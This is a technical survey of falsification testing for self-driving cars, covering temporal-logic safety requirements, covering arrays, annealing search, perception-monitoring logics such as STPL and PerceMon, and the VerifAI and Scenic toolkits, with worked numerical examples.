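
The formulas use seven symbols. The symbol coll refers to one object i, such as a pedestrian. W, D and E refer to an object and s, which is either one sensor or the combined output of all the sensors. B, B↓ and FC describe the car.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| coll | the gap between the car and the object is below a small threshold | true positions |
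| W | the object is physically visible to the sensor | the simulator's model of visibility |
| D | the sensor detects the object | the sensor's output, matched to the true object |
| E | the distance between the object's true and estimated positions | true position and the sensor's output |
| B | the car is using more than half of its braking force | the brake signal |
| B↓ | the car releases the brake (B is true now and false at the next sample) | the brake signal |
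| FC | the car is on course for a collision | a prediction from true positions and motion |

- **R1.** The car does not collide with an object: □ ¬coll
- **R2.** A sensor detects a visible object within t1 seconds: □( (W ∧ ¬D) → ◇[0,t1] (D ∨ ¬W) )
- **R3.** The error in an object's position does not stay large: □( (W ∧ (¬D ∨ E > ε)) → ◇[0,t1] (¬W ∨ (D ∧ E < ε)) )
- **R4.** A collision does not follow soon after a sensor fault: □ ¬( □[0,t1] (¬coll ∧ W ∧ (¬D ∨ E > ε)) ∧ ◇(t1,t2] coll )
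- **R5.** The car does not brake hard needlessly or too often: □( ¬□[0,t1] (B ∧ ¬FC) ∧ ¬( B↓ ∧ ◇(0,t2] (B↓ ∧ ◇(0,t2] B↓) ) )

Only B and B↓ come from the car alone. The other five need ground truth, the actual state of the world rather than what the sensors report. A simulator has this information, but on a test track engineers need extra instruments to get it. Tuncali and colleagues consider R2 relatively easy to check with real equipment, but say that estimating E takes more work.

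### Reading R2 and R4

In R2, "W ∧ ¬D" describes the problem, a visible object that the sensor does not detect. "◇[0,t1] (D ∨ ¬W)" requires that, within t1 seconds, the sensor detects the object or the object disappears from view. Without "¬W", a sensor would violate the requirement whenever an undetected pedestrian stepped behind a van before the deadline. The arrow makes the deadline apply only if the problem has occurred, and the outer □ repeats the check at every moment of the run.

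Suppose t1 is 1 second and a pedestrian comes into view at 2.0 seconds. If the camera first detects the pedestrian at 2.8 seconds, the trace satisfies R2. If the first detection is at 3.3 seconds, the trace violates R2, because the window from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds contains no detection.

"D ∨ ¬W" is the negation of "W ∧ ¬D", so R2 forbids only a full t1 seconds in which the object is visible and undetected throughout. A single detection ends such a stretch, so a camera that detected the pedestrian for one frame every 0.9 seconds and lost them in between would pass. An engineer who wants steady detection needs a stronger formula.

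R4 describes two consecutive time windows. In the first, "□[0,t1]" means that three conditions hold at every moment for t1 seconds: the car has not hit the object, the object is visible, and the sensor either misses it or misplaces it by more than ε. In the second, "◇(t1,t2] coll" means that the car hits the object after t1 and no later than t2. The "¬" in front forbids this sequence, and the outer "□" forbids it wherever in the run it starts.

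Suppose t1 is 1 second and t2 is 3 seconds, and the camera misses a visible pedestrian from 2.0 to 3.2 seconds, then tracks them correctly. A collision at 4.5 seconds would violate R4, but one at 6.5 seconds would not, because it comes more than 3 seconds after the start of any 1-second window that falls entirely within the fault.

### Collisions that the car could not avoid

The obvious requirement for a car, "never collide", works badly when the search also controls the other vehicles, because the search can cause crashes from which an engineer learns very little about the test car. Minimising the robustness of R1 means minimising the distance to the nearest object, and the easiest way to do that may be to steer another car into the test car. If the other cars can move freely enough, no driver could escape them. *AuthSim* (2025) gives the examples of a car that rams the test car from behind,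 although the test car has not braked suddenly, and a car that deliberately hits the test car's side.

Other traffic can cause the same problem even when no optimiser controls it. *AETHER* (2026) compares simulations in which the other cars replay recorded movements with ones in which they react. The replayed cars caused 200 collisions for which the test car was not at fault, and 98 per cent of these were rear-end collisions. The test car had braked hard just beforehand in only 6 per cent of them. When the other cars could react, these collisions became less frequent for all four driving programs, but the rate of at-fault collisions did not clearly change.

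Tuncali and colleagues suggest two remedies: apply R1 only to objects that do not move, or add assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a collision. Several later projects use the second remedy and check whether an escape was physically possible. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, examine the last two seconds before each crash. They count the crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead greater than

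v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

where v is its speed in metres per second and 6.5 m/s² is the assumed maximum braking. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 32.3 metres. By this measure, 40 per cent of the crashes that their search found were avoidable in one setup and 80 per cent in another, which used a different speed policy for the car. They chose the thresholds themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

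*ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts hazards into a car's path, allows stronger braking, of up to 8 m/s², but no steering around the obstacle. With half a second's notice, a collision was unavoidable in 22 per cent of the tests in one of its datasets and 28 per cent in the other. With longer notice, a collision was avoidable in every test. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) instead tries a set of possible paths for the car and discards the scenario if all of them end in a collision.

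Regulators make a similar distinction. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the 2021 UN Regulation 157 uses models of a human driver's emergency reactions to separate preventable motorway accidents from unpreventable ones. An automated system must avoid the preventable accidents but can only reduce the severity of the others. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a newer draft regulation covers fully autonomous vehicles and requires them to drive at least as well as a competent human. The draft will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object (United Nations, 2026).

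R4 instead filters crashes by how the sensors performed beforehand. If another car runs a red light at a speed that leaves no time to react, and the test car tracks it correctly throughout, the run violates R1 but satisfies R4. A search that minimises the robustness of R4 therefore targets crashes that follow a perception error, and engineers can use these crashes to debug a specific part of the car.

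The filter wrongly flags an unavoidable crash as a violation of R4 if the camera happened to fail just before it, and it misses a crash caused by bad planning if the sensors worked. The team also points out that a violation of R4 shows only a correlation, because the sensor fault need not have caused the collision that followed. One way to check is to repeat the run but give the planner the true positions. If the car still crashes, the sensor fault cannot fully explain the collision.

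### Covering arrays

Some of the parameters in these tests are categories, such as the model of a parked car. Others, such as colour, affect the camera's neural network in ways that are hard to predict. Tuncali and colleagues show this in one scene by keeping every object in the same place. SqueezeDet detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were changed to white, it missed the car. When the white car was then swapped for a different model, SqueezeDet detected the car but missed the pedestrian. Because the errors depend on combinations of parameters, testing one parameter at a time could miss them.

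Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. A covering array is a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any small group of parameters, usually any two or three. For three parameters with two values each, there are eight possible tests, but four are enough to cover all pairs:

| Test | Car | Trousers | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | white | white | no |
| 2 | white | blue | yes |
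| 3 | blue | white | yes |
| 4 | blue | blue | no |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. For example, the car and fog columns include a white car without fog, a white car with fog, a blue car with fog and a blue car without fog. But the list never combines a white car, white trousers and fog, so it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

Testing pairs of values instead of every combination saves more tests as the number of parameters grows. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, used 16 parameters, most of them with five values. That made about 31 billion combinations, but 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs. The team cites studies of software in which testing two to four inputs at a time could find more than 90 per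 cent of failures. It is less clear whether neural networks fail in equally simple combinations.

A covering array also needs a fixed list of values for each parameter. The 2018 team used only four values for the pedestrian's walking speed, so the array did not test the speeds in between.

### The two-stage search

Sim-ATAV therefore first simulates every test in the covering array and computes the robustness of each trace. It then runs simulated annealing from the most promising tests, adjusting the parameters to look for violations nearby.

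The 2018 experiments compared this with two simpler strategies. In the scenario, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, crosses in front of the test car and then turns back. The car's software was so simple that collisions were easy to find, so the team searched for what they call glancing cases, in which the car barely hits something at very low speed or barely misses it. The search minimises the absolute value of robustness, bringing it as close to zero as possible. Glancing cases also reduce the problem of unavoidable crashes, since a slightly earlier reaction might have prevented a collision at very low speed.

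Each strategy had 20 trials of 200 simulations. The first chose all parameters at random. The second ran the 47 covering-array tests, then used the other 153 simulations to vary the continuous parameters at random, starting from the tests whose results were closest to zero. The third did the same but varied the parameters by annealing. On average, annealing came closest to a glancing case and the fully random strategy did worst, so both stages seem to have helped. The comparison used a single scenario and a car that relied entirely on its camera.

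### The pedestrian scenario

The first scenario in the 2019 study takes place on a straight two-lane road with cars parked on the right. A pedestrian walks out in front of one of them. The search can vary the test car's speed and its position in the lane, the pedestrian's speed, the model and colour of the parked car, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes. The camera is the only active sensor.

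The team built a covering array with three-way coverage of the parameters that seemed most important for avoiding a collision (the two speeds, the position in the lane and the model of the parked car) and two-way coverage of the others. The resulting 195 tests took 2 hours and 10 minutes. For each requirement, annealing then started from the test with the lowest positive robustness and ran 300 more simulations, which took about three and a half hours.

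| Requirement | Violations in the 195 covering-array tests | Further violations found by annealing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1, no collision | 67 | 5 |
| R2, timely detection | 65 | 8 |
| R4, no collision soon after a sensor fault | 67 | 12 |

The second stage started from tests the car had passed, so it unsurprisingly produced far fewer violations per simulation. The 2019 study did not compare this stage with random search, so these numbers do not show how much annealing contributed.

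R1 and R4 were each violated in 67 runs. Every run that violates R4 contains a collision, so it also violates R1, provided that both formulas use the same objects and the same collision threshold. If they do, the same 67 runs violated both requirements, and every collision in the covering array came soon after a sensor fault. R4 therefore excluded none of the collisions counted under R1 in this scenario, which makes sense for a car that has only a camera and brakes only for what it detects.

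At least two of those 67 runs satisfied R2. If the time limit t1 was the same in both formulas, the camera detected the pedestrian at least some of the time in these runs but reported the wrong position. R3 describes this kind of error, but the team did not test R3 separately.

### A red light and needless braking

In the second scenario, the test car turns left at a junction with traffic lights. One oncoming car makes a legal left turn, and another drives through a red light. The search controls the speeds, starting distances and lane positions of the cars. The car that runs the light can travel at up to 35 m/s (126 km/h), so collisions are easy to produce and many would be uninteresting. The team therefore used R4, with all three sensor types active.

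Annealing found a violation after 58 simulations, in about two hours. The test car estimated the position of the car running the light incorrectly, so it predicted no collision and kept going. It made an emergency stop when it detected the danger, but too late. From this sequence, engineers know to examine the step that turns sensor data into the other car's position and predicted path.

In the third scenario, the test car and an oncoming car both turn left. The parameter ranges make a collision unlikely, but the cars briefly head towards each other, which may trigger the emergency brakes unnecessarily. The team tested R5, which forbids t1 seconds of continuous hard braking when no collision is predicted. It also forbids three brake releases, each within t2 seconds of the one before.

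The search found a violation after 232 simulations, which took 9 hours and 40 minutes. The car released the brake at 5.46, 5.60 and 5.85 seconds. The gaps of 0.14 and 0.25 seconds are both shorter than t2, which was set to 0.5 seconds, so the trace violates the second part of the formula. It satisfies the first part because no burst of hard braking lasted 0.6 seconds, the value of t1. The predicted distance between the cars never fell below half a metre, the threshold for FC, so by that standard all the hard braking was unnecessary. But the second part does not include FC, so three quick releases during a real emergency would also violate it.

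### What a one-third failure rate means

The car collided in 34 per cent of the covering-array tests in the pedestrian scenario. This rate does not estimate how often it would hit a pedestrian in traffic, because a covering array spreads its tests across combinations of values regardless of how common they are, and the team deliberately chose difficult values. The pedestrian moves at up to 6 m/s, a fast run, and the car starts at between 36 and 108 km/h.

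The team placed the car so that it would be 1.4 seconds from a collision when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. If the car starts braking at that moment at 6.5 m/s², it can stop before reaching the pedestrian only if it was travelling at 18.2 m/s (66 km/h) or less. At 8 m/s², the limit is 22.4 m/s (81 km/h). A faster car might still miss the pedestrian, who keeps moving, or avoid a collision by seeing them and braking earlier. But some of the 67 collisions may have been physically unavoidable, and neither R1 nor R4 would distinguish them from the rest.

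The test car was also much simpler than a commercial one. In this scenario it had no working radar or lidar, and its detector, which dates from 2017, was designed for accuracy similar to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence about current self-driving cars. It does show that the method can find many failures on a standard desktop computer, at about 40 seconds per test.

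Newer driving software can also fail this kind of test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 14 simulated scenarios, and the system passed six. It avoided pedestrians at marked crossings but failed when they crossed elsewhere, as the pedestrian does in the Sim-ATAV scenario.

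## Requirements on what a perception system reports: TQTL, STPL and PerceMon

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Several of its sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not settle on one class of object, so the car could not predict the pedestrian's path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses this accident to argue that perception systems need requirements of their own. Its first example requires the system to assign a class to every new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears.

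A requirement like this constrains only the list of objects that the system reports, without defining what a pedestrian looks like. The team writes such requirements in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which extends Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL). Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced TQTL in 2018.

### Why STL is not enough

An STL formula refers to a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance. A perception system instead outputs a list of objects for each frame, and the number of objects can change from one frame to the next. Each object has an ID number, a class, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a bounding box.

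A requirement might be that every cyclist detected now is still detected in the next frame. To express this in STL, an engineer could define signals such as "cyclist 1 detected" and "cyclist 2 detected" and write a clause for each. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) point out in *PerceMon* that this works for a fixed number of objects but not for arbitrarily many. STL also has no way to compare an object in one frame with an object in another. Requirements R2 and R3 of Sim-ATAV avoid these problems because each refers to one object that the simulator has placed and can identify.

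### What the new logics add

TQTL adds three things to temporal logic:

- **Quantifiers over objects.** "∀a" means "for every object a in the current frame", and "∃b" means "there is an object b in the current frame".
- **Freezing.** "∀a@x" also stores the current frame as x. The rest of the formula can then use a's attributes as they were in that frame, and can measure the time or the number of frames since x.
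- **Attributes.** C(a) is the object's class and P(a) is the system's confidence in it.

STPL adds regions, using a spatial logic called S4u. The symbol σ(a) stands for the set of points inside the box around object a. A formula can intersect two boxes, compare their areas, or check whether one contains the other. The spatial versions of "always" and "eventually" give, respectively, the intersection and the union of the regions an object occupies over a period. With these additions, an engineer can require that objects do not jump across the image, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point.

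The expression "a = b" means that two objects have the same ID. It therefore relies on a tracker, a program that links the detections of one object across frames.

### One requirement on three frames

Suppose that whenever the system reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.8, the next frame must contain the same cyclist, and the new box must cover at least 30 per cent of the old one. In STPL:

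□ ∀a@x ( (C(a) = cyclist ∧ P(a) > 0.8) → ○ ∃b ( b = a ∧ C(b) = cyclist ∧ Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(σ(a)) ) )

The circle means "in the next frame". This example uses its weak version, which counts as true in the last frame. The symbol ⊓ means intersection. Because the formula freezes a, σ(a) is still the old box when the formula compares it with σ(b), the new one. Here are three invented frames, with coordinates in pixels:

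| Frame | ID | Class | Confidence | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | cyclist | 0.90 | 100 to 200 | 100 to 300 |
| 0 | 2 | car | 0.95 | 400 to 600 | 150 to 250 |
| 1 | 1 | cyclist | 0.88 | 130 to 230 | 100 to 300 |
| 1 | 2 | car | 0.94 | 405 to 605 | 150 to 250 |
| 1 | 3 | cyclist | 0.55 | 700 to 740 | 120 to 200 |
| 2 | 1 | cyclist | 0.86 | 210 to 310 | 100 to 300 |
| 2 | 2 | car | 0.95 | 410 to 610 | 150 to 250 |

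In frame 0, the condition applies only to object 1, whose box has an area of 100 × 200 = 20,000 pixels. Its box in frame 1 overlaps its frame 0 box from x = 130 to x = 200, an area of 70 × 200 = 14,000 pixels. The overlap is 70 per cent of the frame 0 box, so frame 0 passes.

In frame 1, the condition again applies to object 1. Its box in the next frame overlaps the current one only from x = 210 to x = 230, an area of 4,000 pixels or 20 per cent, so frame 1 fails. Object 3 disappears after frame 1, but its confidence was too low for the requirement to apply. Frame 2 passes because it is the last frame. The recording therefore violates the requirement. The cause could be a fast cyclist, a low frame rate, or a tracker that assigned the number 1 to someone else.

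A small error can stop such a formula from catching violations. Balakrishnan and colleagues print a similar overlap requirement with "b = a → overlap" where this one has "b = a ∧ overlap". An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so any object in the frame other than a satisfies their version. In the example, the car would make frame 1 pass. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call STPL formulas "rather complex even for experts" and are developing PyFoReL, a Python-like language for writing them.

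### Violations in driving data

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried their requirements on six frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They used the detector SqueezeDet, which Sim-ATAV also uses, and assigned the object IDs by hand. The detections violated the requirement that an object's class stay constant. SqueezeDet labelled object 2 a cyclist in one frame, with a confidence of 0.57, and a pedestrian in the next, with 0.65, although the new box covers 86 per cent of the old one.

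A second requirement, that new objects remain for at least two more frames, also failed. Object 4, a pedestrian, is missing from the second frame, but the coordinates show a pedestrian in almost the same place numbered 3, and the pedestrian who previously had that number is gone. The problem is therefore real, but the formula flagged the wrong pedestrian. The team reports that a third requirement, that an object's boxes overlap from frame to frame, held. The renumbering should have broken it too, because the first two boxes numbered 3 do not touch.

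If the IDs are unreliable, an engineer can replace "same ID" with "same class and overlapping box". The formula becomes longer, and it works only if the frame rate is high enough for an object's successive boxes to overlap.

The team's largest test treated the labels of the KITTI tracking benchmark as the output of a perception system. The requirement was that if an object disappears when it is not near the edge of the image, another object must have hidden it. The monitor found inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, it found three such frames in less than two seconds. In each, a car was labelled "largely occluded" one frame after being labelled "partly occluded". These faults are in the dataset and are not evidence about any detector, but developers train and score detectors on such labels.

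The team also found a car missing from the annotations in nuScenes, another public dataset. The camera image showed the car, but no lidar points fell on it, so it was absent from the lidar annotations until the next frame. This violated a requirement that a car approaching in the drivable area must have been present one frame earlier.

### The cost of monitoring

Nested quantifiers add the most to the monitor's running time. With 20 objects in a frame and three nested object variables, the monitor may have to check 20³ = 8,000 combinations. The worst-case time also grows with the square of the number of frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured running times on a laptop processor, using the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, with 20 to 24 objects in the fullest frame.

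| Requirement | Nested object variables | Spatial operators | 25 frames | 200 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All boxes stay inside a given area | 1 | no | 0.002 s | 0.008 s |
| Some object moves to the right | 2 | no | 0.13 s | 11.3 s |
| No box moves or changes size (compared frame by frame) | 2 | yes | 1.25 s | 63.5 s |
| No box moves or changes size (union equals intersection) | 1 | yes | 0.006 s | 0.18 s |
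| A vanished object was close to another | 3 | no | 1.16 s | 33.7 s |
| A vanished object's box overlapped another | 3 | yes | 2.23 s | 46.9 s |

The third and fourth rows express the same requirement, but the fourth is about 360 times faster on 200 frames, so how an engineer writes a formula can affect running time more than what the formula requires. The fourth row uses the spatial "always" and "eventually" to compare the intersection of all of an object's boxes with their union. If the two are equal, the box has never changed. This version needs only one object variable.

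Monitoring time also depends on the number of objects. On artificial data with 25 frames, the last requirement in the table took 0.06 seconds with 5 objects per frame and 20 seconds with 40. Full STPL is PSPACE-hard to monitor, so no known algorithm is fast on every formula. The team's tool therefore focuses on formulas that do not use a variable inside the scope of a later freeze.

For very large datasets, a faster search can first pick out the interesting parts. Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions*, adapt regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, to perception data. Their tool found more than 20,000 matches in 296 milliseconds, but users could not search for the same car in two successive frames. Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception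 Streams*, add quantifiers that make this possible. They also use the tool's answers to train a language model with 3 billion parameters, so that people can search in English. Training raised the model's score for picking the right frames from 48.5 to 87.5 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025. The correct answers for this test came from the pattern matcher, so it remains the better choice when someone can write the formal query.

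### PerceMon: checking frames as they arrive

The STPL tool analyses finished recordings, while PerceMon checks each frame as it arrives and stores only as many past and future frames as the formula needs. PerceMon's language, Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL), also extends TQTL with operations on boxes.

Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to CARLA, a driving simulator, and monitored an object detector called YOLO and a tracker called DeepSORT. In one scenario, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset. In the other, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. The team monitored two requirements:

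- If the system reports an object with a confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7.
- Each object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 per cent.

| Average number of objects | Time per frame, consistent detection | Time per frame, overlapping boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
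| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

A camera that records 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds to process each frame, so PerceMon is easily fast enough for ten objects. It is less certain that PerceMon could keep up on a crowded street, because going from five objects to ten raised the times by factors of 39 and 27, while the number of pairs only quadrupled. The experiment measured only speed, and the team does not report how many violations PerceMon found or whether they coincided with real perception errors.

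### Consistent output can still be wrong

Some requirements, such as R2 and R3, need ground truth because they refer to the world as well as the system's output. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) includes such a requirement for an aircraft. In automatic take-off mode, whenever a runway incursion occurs, the system must detect it at the next time point with probability above 0.99. Checking this on recordings requires labels that mark when incursions occurred.

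PerceMon's two requirements, by contrast, compare the system's output only with its earlier output, so an engineer can check them on unlabelled recordings or on a moving car. STPL can express both kinds of requirement, because a recording may contain the system's output, the ground truth or both.

The weakness of consistency requirements is that "for every object" covers only the objects that the system reports. A detector can miss a pedestrian in every frame and still satisfy the formula, and an empty list of objects satisfies it too. A detector also passes if it always labels a cyclist as a pedestrian or always reports a car as two metres farther away than it is.

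A correct system can also violate a consistency requirement. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image, a good detector may report them immediately with high confidence. This report violates PerceMon's first requirement, because the previous frame did not contain the pedestrian.

Complete misses are common enough to matter. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector, on 6,019 frames from nuScenes. In 15 per cent of them, it missed at least one road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres. They trained a second network to recognise these frames from CenterPoint's internal activity. This network needs labels only for training.

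It scored 0.704 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had to flag 76 per cent of the frames without a miss to catch 95 per cent of the frames with one. CenterPoint's own confidence did worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which raises the top score. Detecting silent misses without labels remains largely unsolved.

A monitor that raises enough alarms will catch many failures by chance. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) controls for this by comparing each monitor with the same number of alarms at random frames, averaged over 1,000 draws. The same comparison on labelled recordings would show whether violations of PerceMon's requirements predict real errors better than random alarms do.

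### Requirements without an object list

The published version of STPL gives only a true-or-false verdict, which is little help to a falsification search. Hekmatnejad and colleagues list a robustness measure for STPL as future work.

The strongest recent result comes from Embedding Temporal Logic, which has such a measure and doesn't need a list of objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) works with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a trained network converts images. Similar scenes usually have similar embeddings. To express "the gripper is holding the object", an engineer supplies reference images of that situation. The predicate is true if the embedding of the current image is within a set distance of a reference embedding. The margin between the actual distance and this limit serves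 as the predicate's robustness, and the usual temporal operators combine the predicates.

The team tested this logic on recordings of real robot arms carrying out tasks in several phases. The monitor had to recognise each phase, and its average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.813. Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model that answered questions about the images, scored 0.390. A current model might do much better, and the test covered only five tasks. The monitor identified the correct order of the phases in four of the five episodes and failed in the other because the embeddings of the phases were too similar.

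This method still needs some labelled examples, which the engineer uses to set the distance threshold. In a simulated navigation task, a more cautious threshold raised the share of true events that the monitor caught from 83 to 93 per cent, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87 to 79 per cent.

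## VerifAI and Scenic: describing environments and searching them

To test a system against a requirement, someone also has to describe the situations in which to check it. Users of Sim-ATAV do this in a script that lists the objects in a scene and the values their properties may take. VerifAI, an open-source Python toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, works with Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program describes a family of scenes, such as those with a broken-down car behind traffic cones, and can make some more likely than others. VerifAI picks scenes from the family, runs them in a simulator and checks for violations of a requirement.

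### The parts of the toolkit

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, divide the toolkit into four parts:

- The semantic feature space is the set of meaningful scene parameters, such as the position, heading and type of each car. VerifAI searches this space, which is far smaller than the space of all possible camera images.
- The sampler chooses the next test. An active sampler uses the results of earlier tests, and a passive one does not.
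- The property monitor scores each trace. The user supplies an MTL formula or a Python function.
- The error table stores the counterexamples, with one row for each counterexample and one column for each feature.

The simulator is a separate program, connected to VerifAI through a network socket. VerifAI sends it a set of parameter values, and the simulator runs the scene and sends back the trace. To connect a new simulator, a user has to write one function that takes the values and returns the outcome, according to VerifAI's *Servers and Clients*. The software under test can be any code the simulator can run.

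This loop is mainly used for falsification, but VerifAI can also use it for fuzz testing, which runs random variations of a scenario without steering towards failures. Dreossi and colleagues used fuzz testing to recreate a March 2017 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turned left and hit a self-driving car. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The team varied the starting positions and gave the self-driving car a warning from a simulated "smart intersection" to find out how early the warning has to come.

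VerifAI can also search for settings that meet a requirement, which the team calls parameter synthesis. The user negates the requirement, so every counterexample VerifAI finds is a setting that meets the original. The team did this for a network that learns to drive a small car up a steep hill, searching over training algorithms and amounts of training. The remaining uses, counterexample analysis and data augmentation, start from the error table.

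### A short Scenic program

The program below adapts an example from VerifAI's *Basic Usage* to the current syntax and adds a second random value and a constraint.

```
1  model scenic.simulators.newtonian.model
2  speed = Range(5, 15)
3  gap = Range(5, 15)
4  ego = new Object with velocity (0, speed)
5  other = new Object at (gap, 0), with velocity (-10, 10)
6  require gap > speed
7  terminate after 2 seconds
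8  record final (distance to other) as dist
```

Line 1 loads a simple physics simulator that comes with Scenic. Lines 2 and 3 define two random numbers, each drawn uniformly between 5 and 15. Line 4 creates the ego, the usual name for the vehicle under test, and sends it straight ahead at the chosen speed. Line 5 places a second object to its right, moving diagonally towards the ego's path. Line 6 is the constraint. Line 7 ends the run after two seconds, and line 8 records the final distance between the objects.

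Without line 6, every combination of speed and gap would be equally likely. Scenic enforces the constraint by rejection. It draws both numbers, checks the condition, and draws again if the condition fails. For example, it discards a speed of 12 with a gap of 9 but keeps a speed of 7 with a gap of 13. Half of all draws fail, so Scenic needs two attempts per scene on average.

Rejection also changes the distribution. The speed is above 10 in half of the raw draws but in only a quarter of the accepted scenes, because a fast ego car meets the constraint only when the gap is large. An engineer who adds a constraint to keep scenes realistic can therefore unintentionally make fast cars less common.

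Scenic may fail to generate a scene if a constraint is very strict. By default, it stops after 2,000 attempts, according to VerifAI's *Search Techniques*. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of satisfying the constraint, Scenic will fail to generate a scene about 14 per cent of the time.

The documentation's version of this example requires the recorded distance to be more than 1 metre. Suppose the speed is 10 metres per second, the gap is 12 metres and neither object changes course. They collide after 1.2 seconds but are 8 metres apart when the run ends, so the run passes. No scene from this program can fail, because the final distance is always at least 5 metres. The example only shows the syntax, but a real test could contain the same mistake. A requirement on the smallest distance during the run would catch the collision.

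Scenic draws its values at random unless the user has VerifAI choose them. According to a note in Scenic's source code, writing `VerifaiRange(5, 15)` instead of `Range(5, 15)` lets VerifAI choose that value. One more line in the program selects the sampler.

### What newer versions added

The first version of Scenic described only the start of a scene, and the simulator controlled what happened next. According to Scenic's release notes, version 2.0 added behaviours, which specify how cars and pedestrians act as the scene unfolds. It also included a prototype for joining scenarios together, which version 2.1 completed. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a behaviour in which a car follows its route through a junction and brakes when any object comes within a set distance. VerifAI chooses that distance, between 10 and 20 metres, as well as the braking force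 and both cars' speeds.

Scenic 3.0 added three-dimensional geometry and exact object shapes. It also uses ray tracing to check whether one object hides another, as when a van hides a pedestrian. Constraints can now be any formula in linear temporal logic, so a user can restrict what happens during a run as well as how it starts. Such a constraint takes more computation to enforce, because Scenic may have to simulate part of a run before rejecting it.

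VerifAI's documentation lists the same uses as the 2019 paper, and the toolkit now supports Scenic's behaviours and searches involving several requirements. VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* warns that, among the original examples, the traffic-cone test needs a commercial version of Webots from 2018 and the reinforcement-learning examples no longer run easily. Researchers have used VerifAI on larger systems, including an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a real car on a test track.

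### Choosing the next test

| Sampler | Type | How it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | passive | draws each value independently of earlier tests |
| Halton | passive | follows a fixed sequence that fills the space evenly |
| Simulated annealing | active | takes a random walk that favours lower robustness |
| Cross-entropy | active | makes values from bad runs more likely |
| Bayesian optimisation | active | fits a statistical model to earlier scores and uses it to pick the next point |
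| Multi-armed bandit | active | balances ranges with many failures against ranges with few tests |

The 2019 paper listed simulated annealing as passive, but the current documentation lists it as active, which fits the method described for S-TaLiRo.

Random sampling leaves clusters and gaps, which the Halton sequence avoids. Its i-th value is i written in base 2, with the digits reversed and placed after the binary point. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in base 2, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. For a speed between 5 and 15, the first four tests use 10, 7.5, 12.5 and 6.25. A second parameter uses base 3, a third uses base 5, and so on through the primes. The user can stop at any time and still have fairly even coverage.

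Cross-entropy sampling starts with a probability for each value and shifts it towards values that produced bad runs. Suppose a parked car can have five colours, each with a probability of 0.2. VerifAI runs a batch of tests, and 7 of the 10 runs with the lowest robustness contain an orange car. If the sampler gives equal weight to the old probability and the new share, orange rises to

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45

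Here is the full update, with an invented split of the other three runs:

| Colour | Old probability | Share of the 10 worst runs | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Silver | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| White | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Blue | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Black | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

For a numerical parameter, VerifAI divides the range into equal buckets and treats each bucket like a colour. The method also works without buckets. The tutorial *Stochastic optimization* uses a bell curve and updates its mean and width with the same kind of weighted average.

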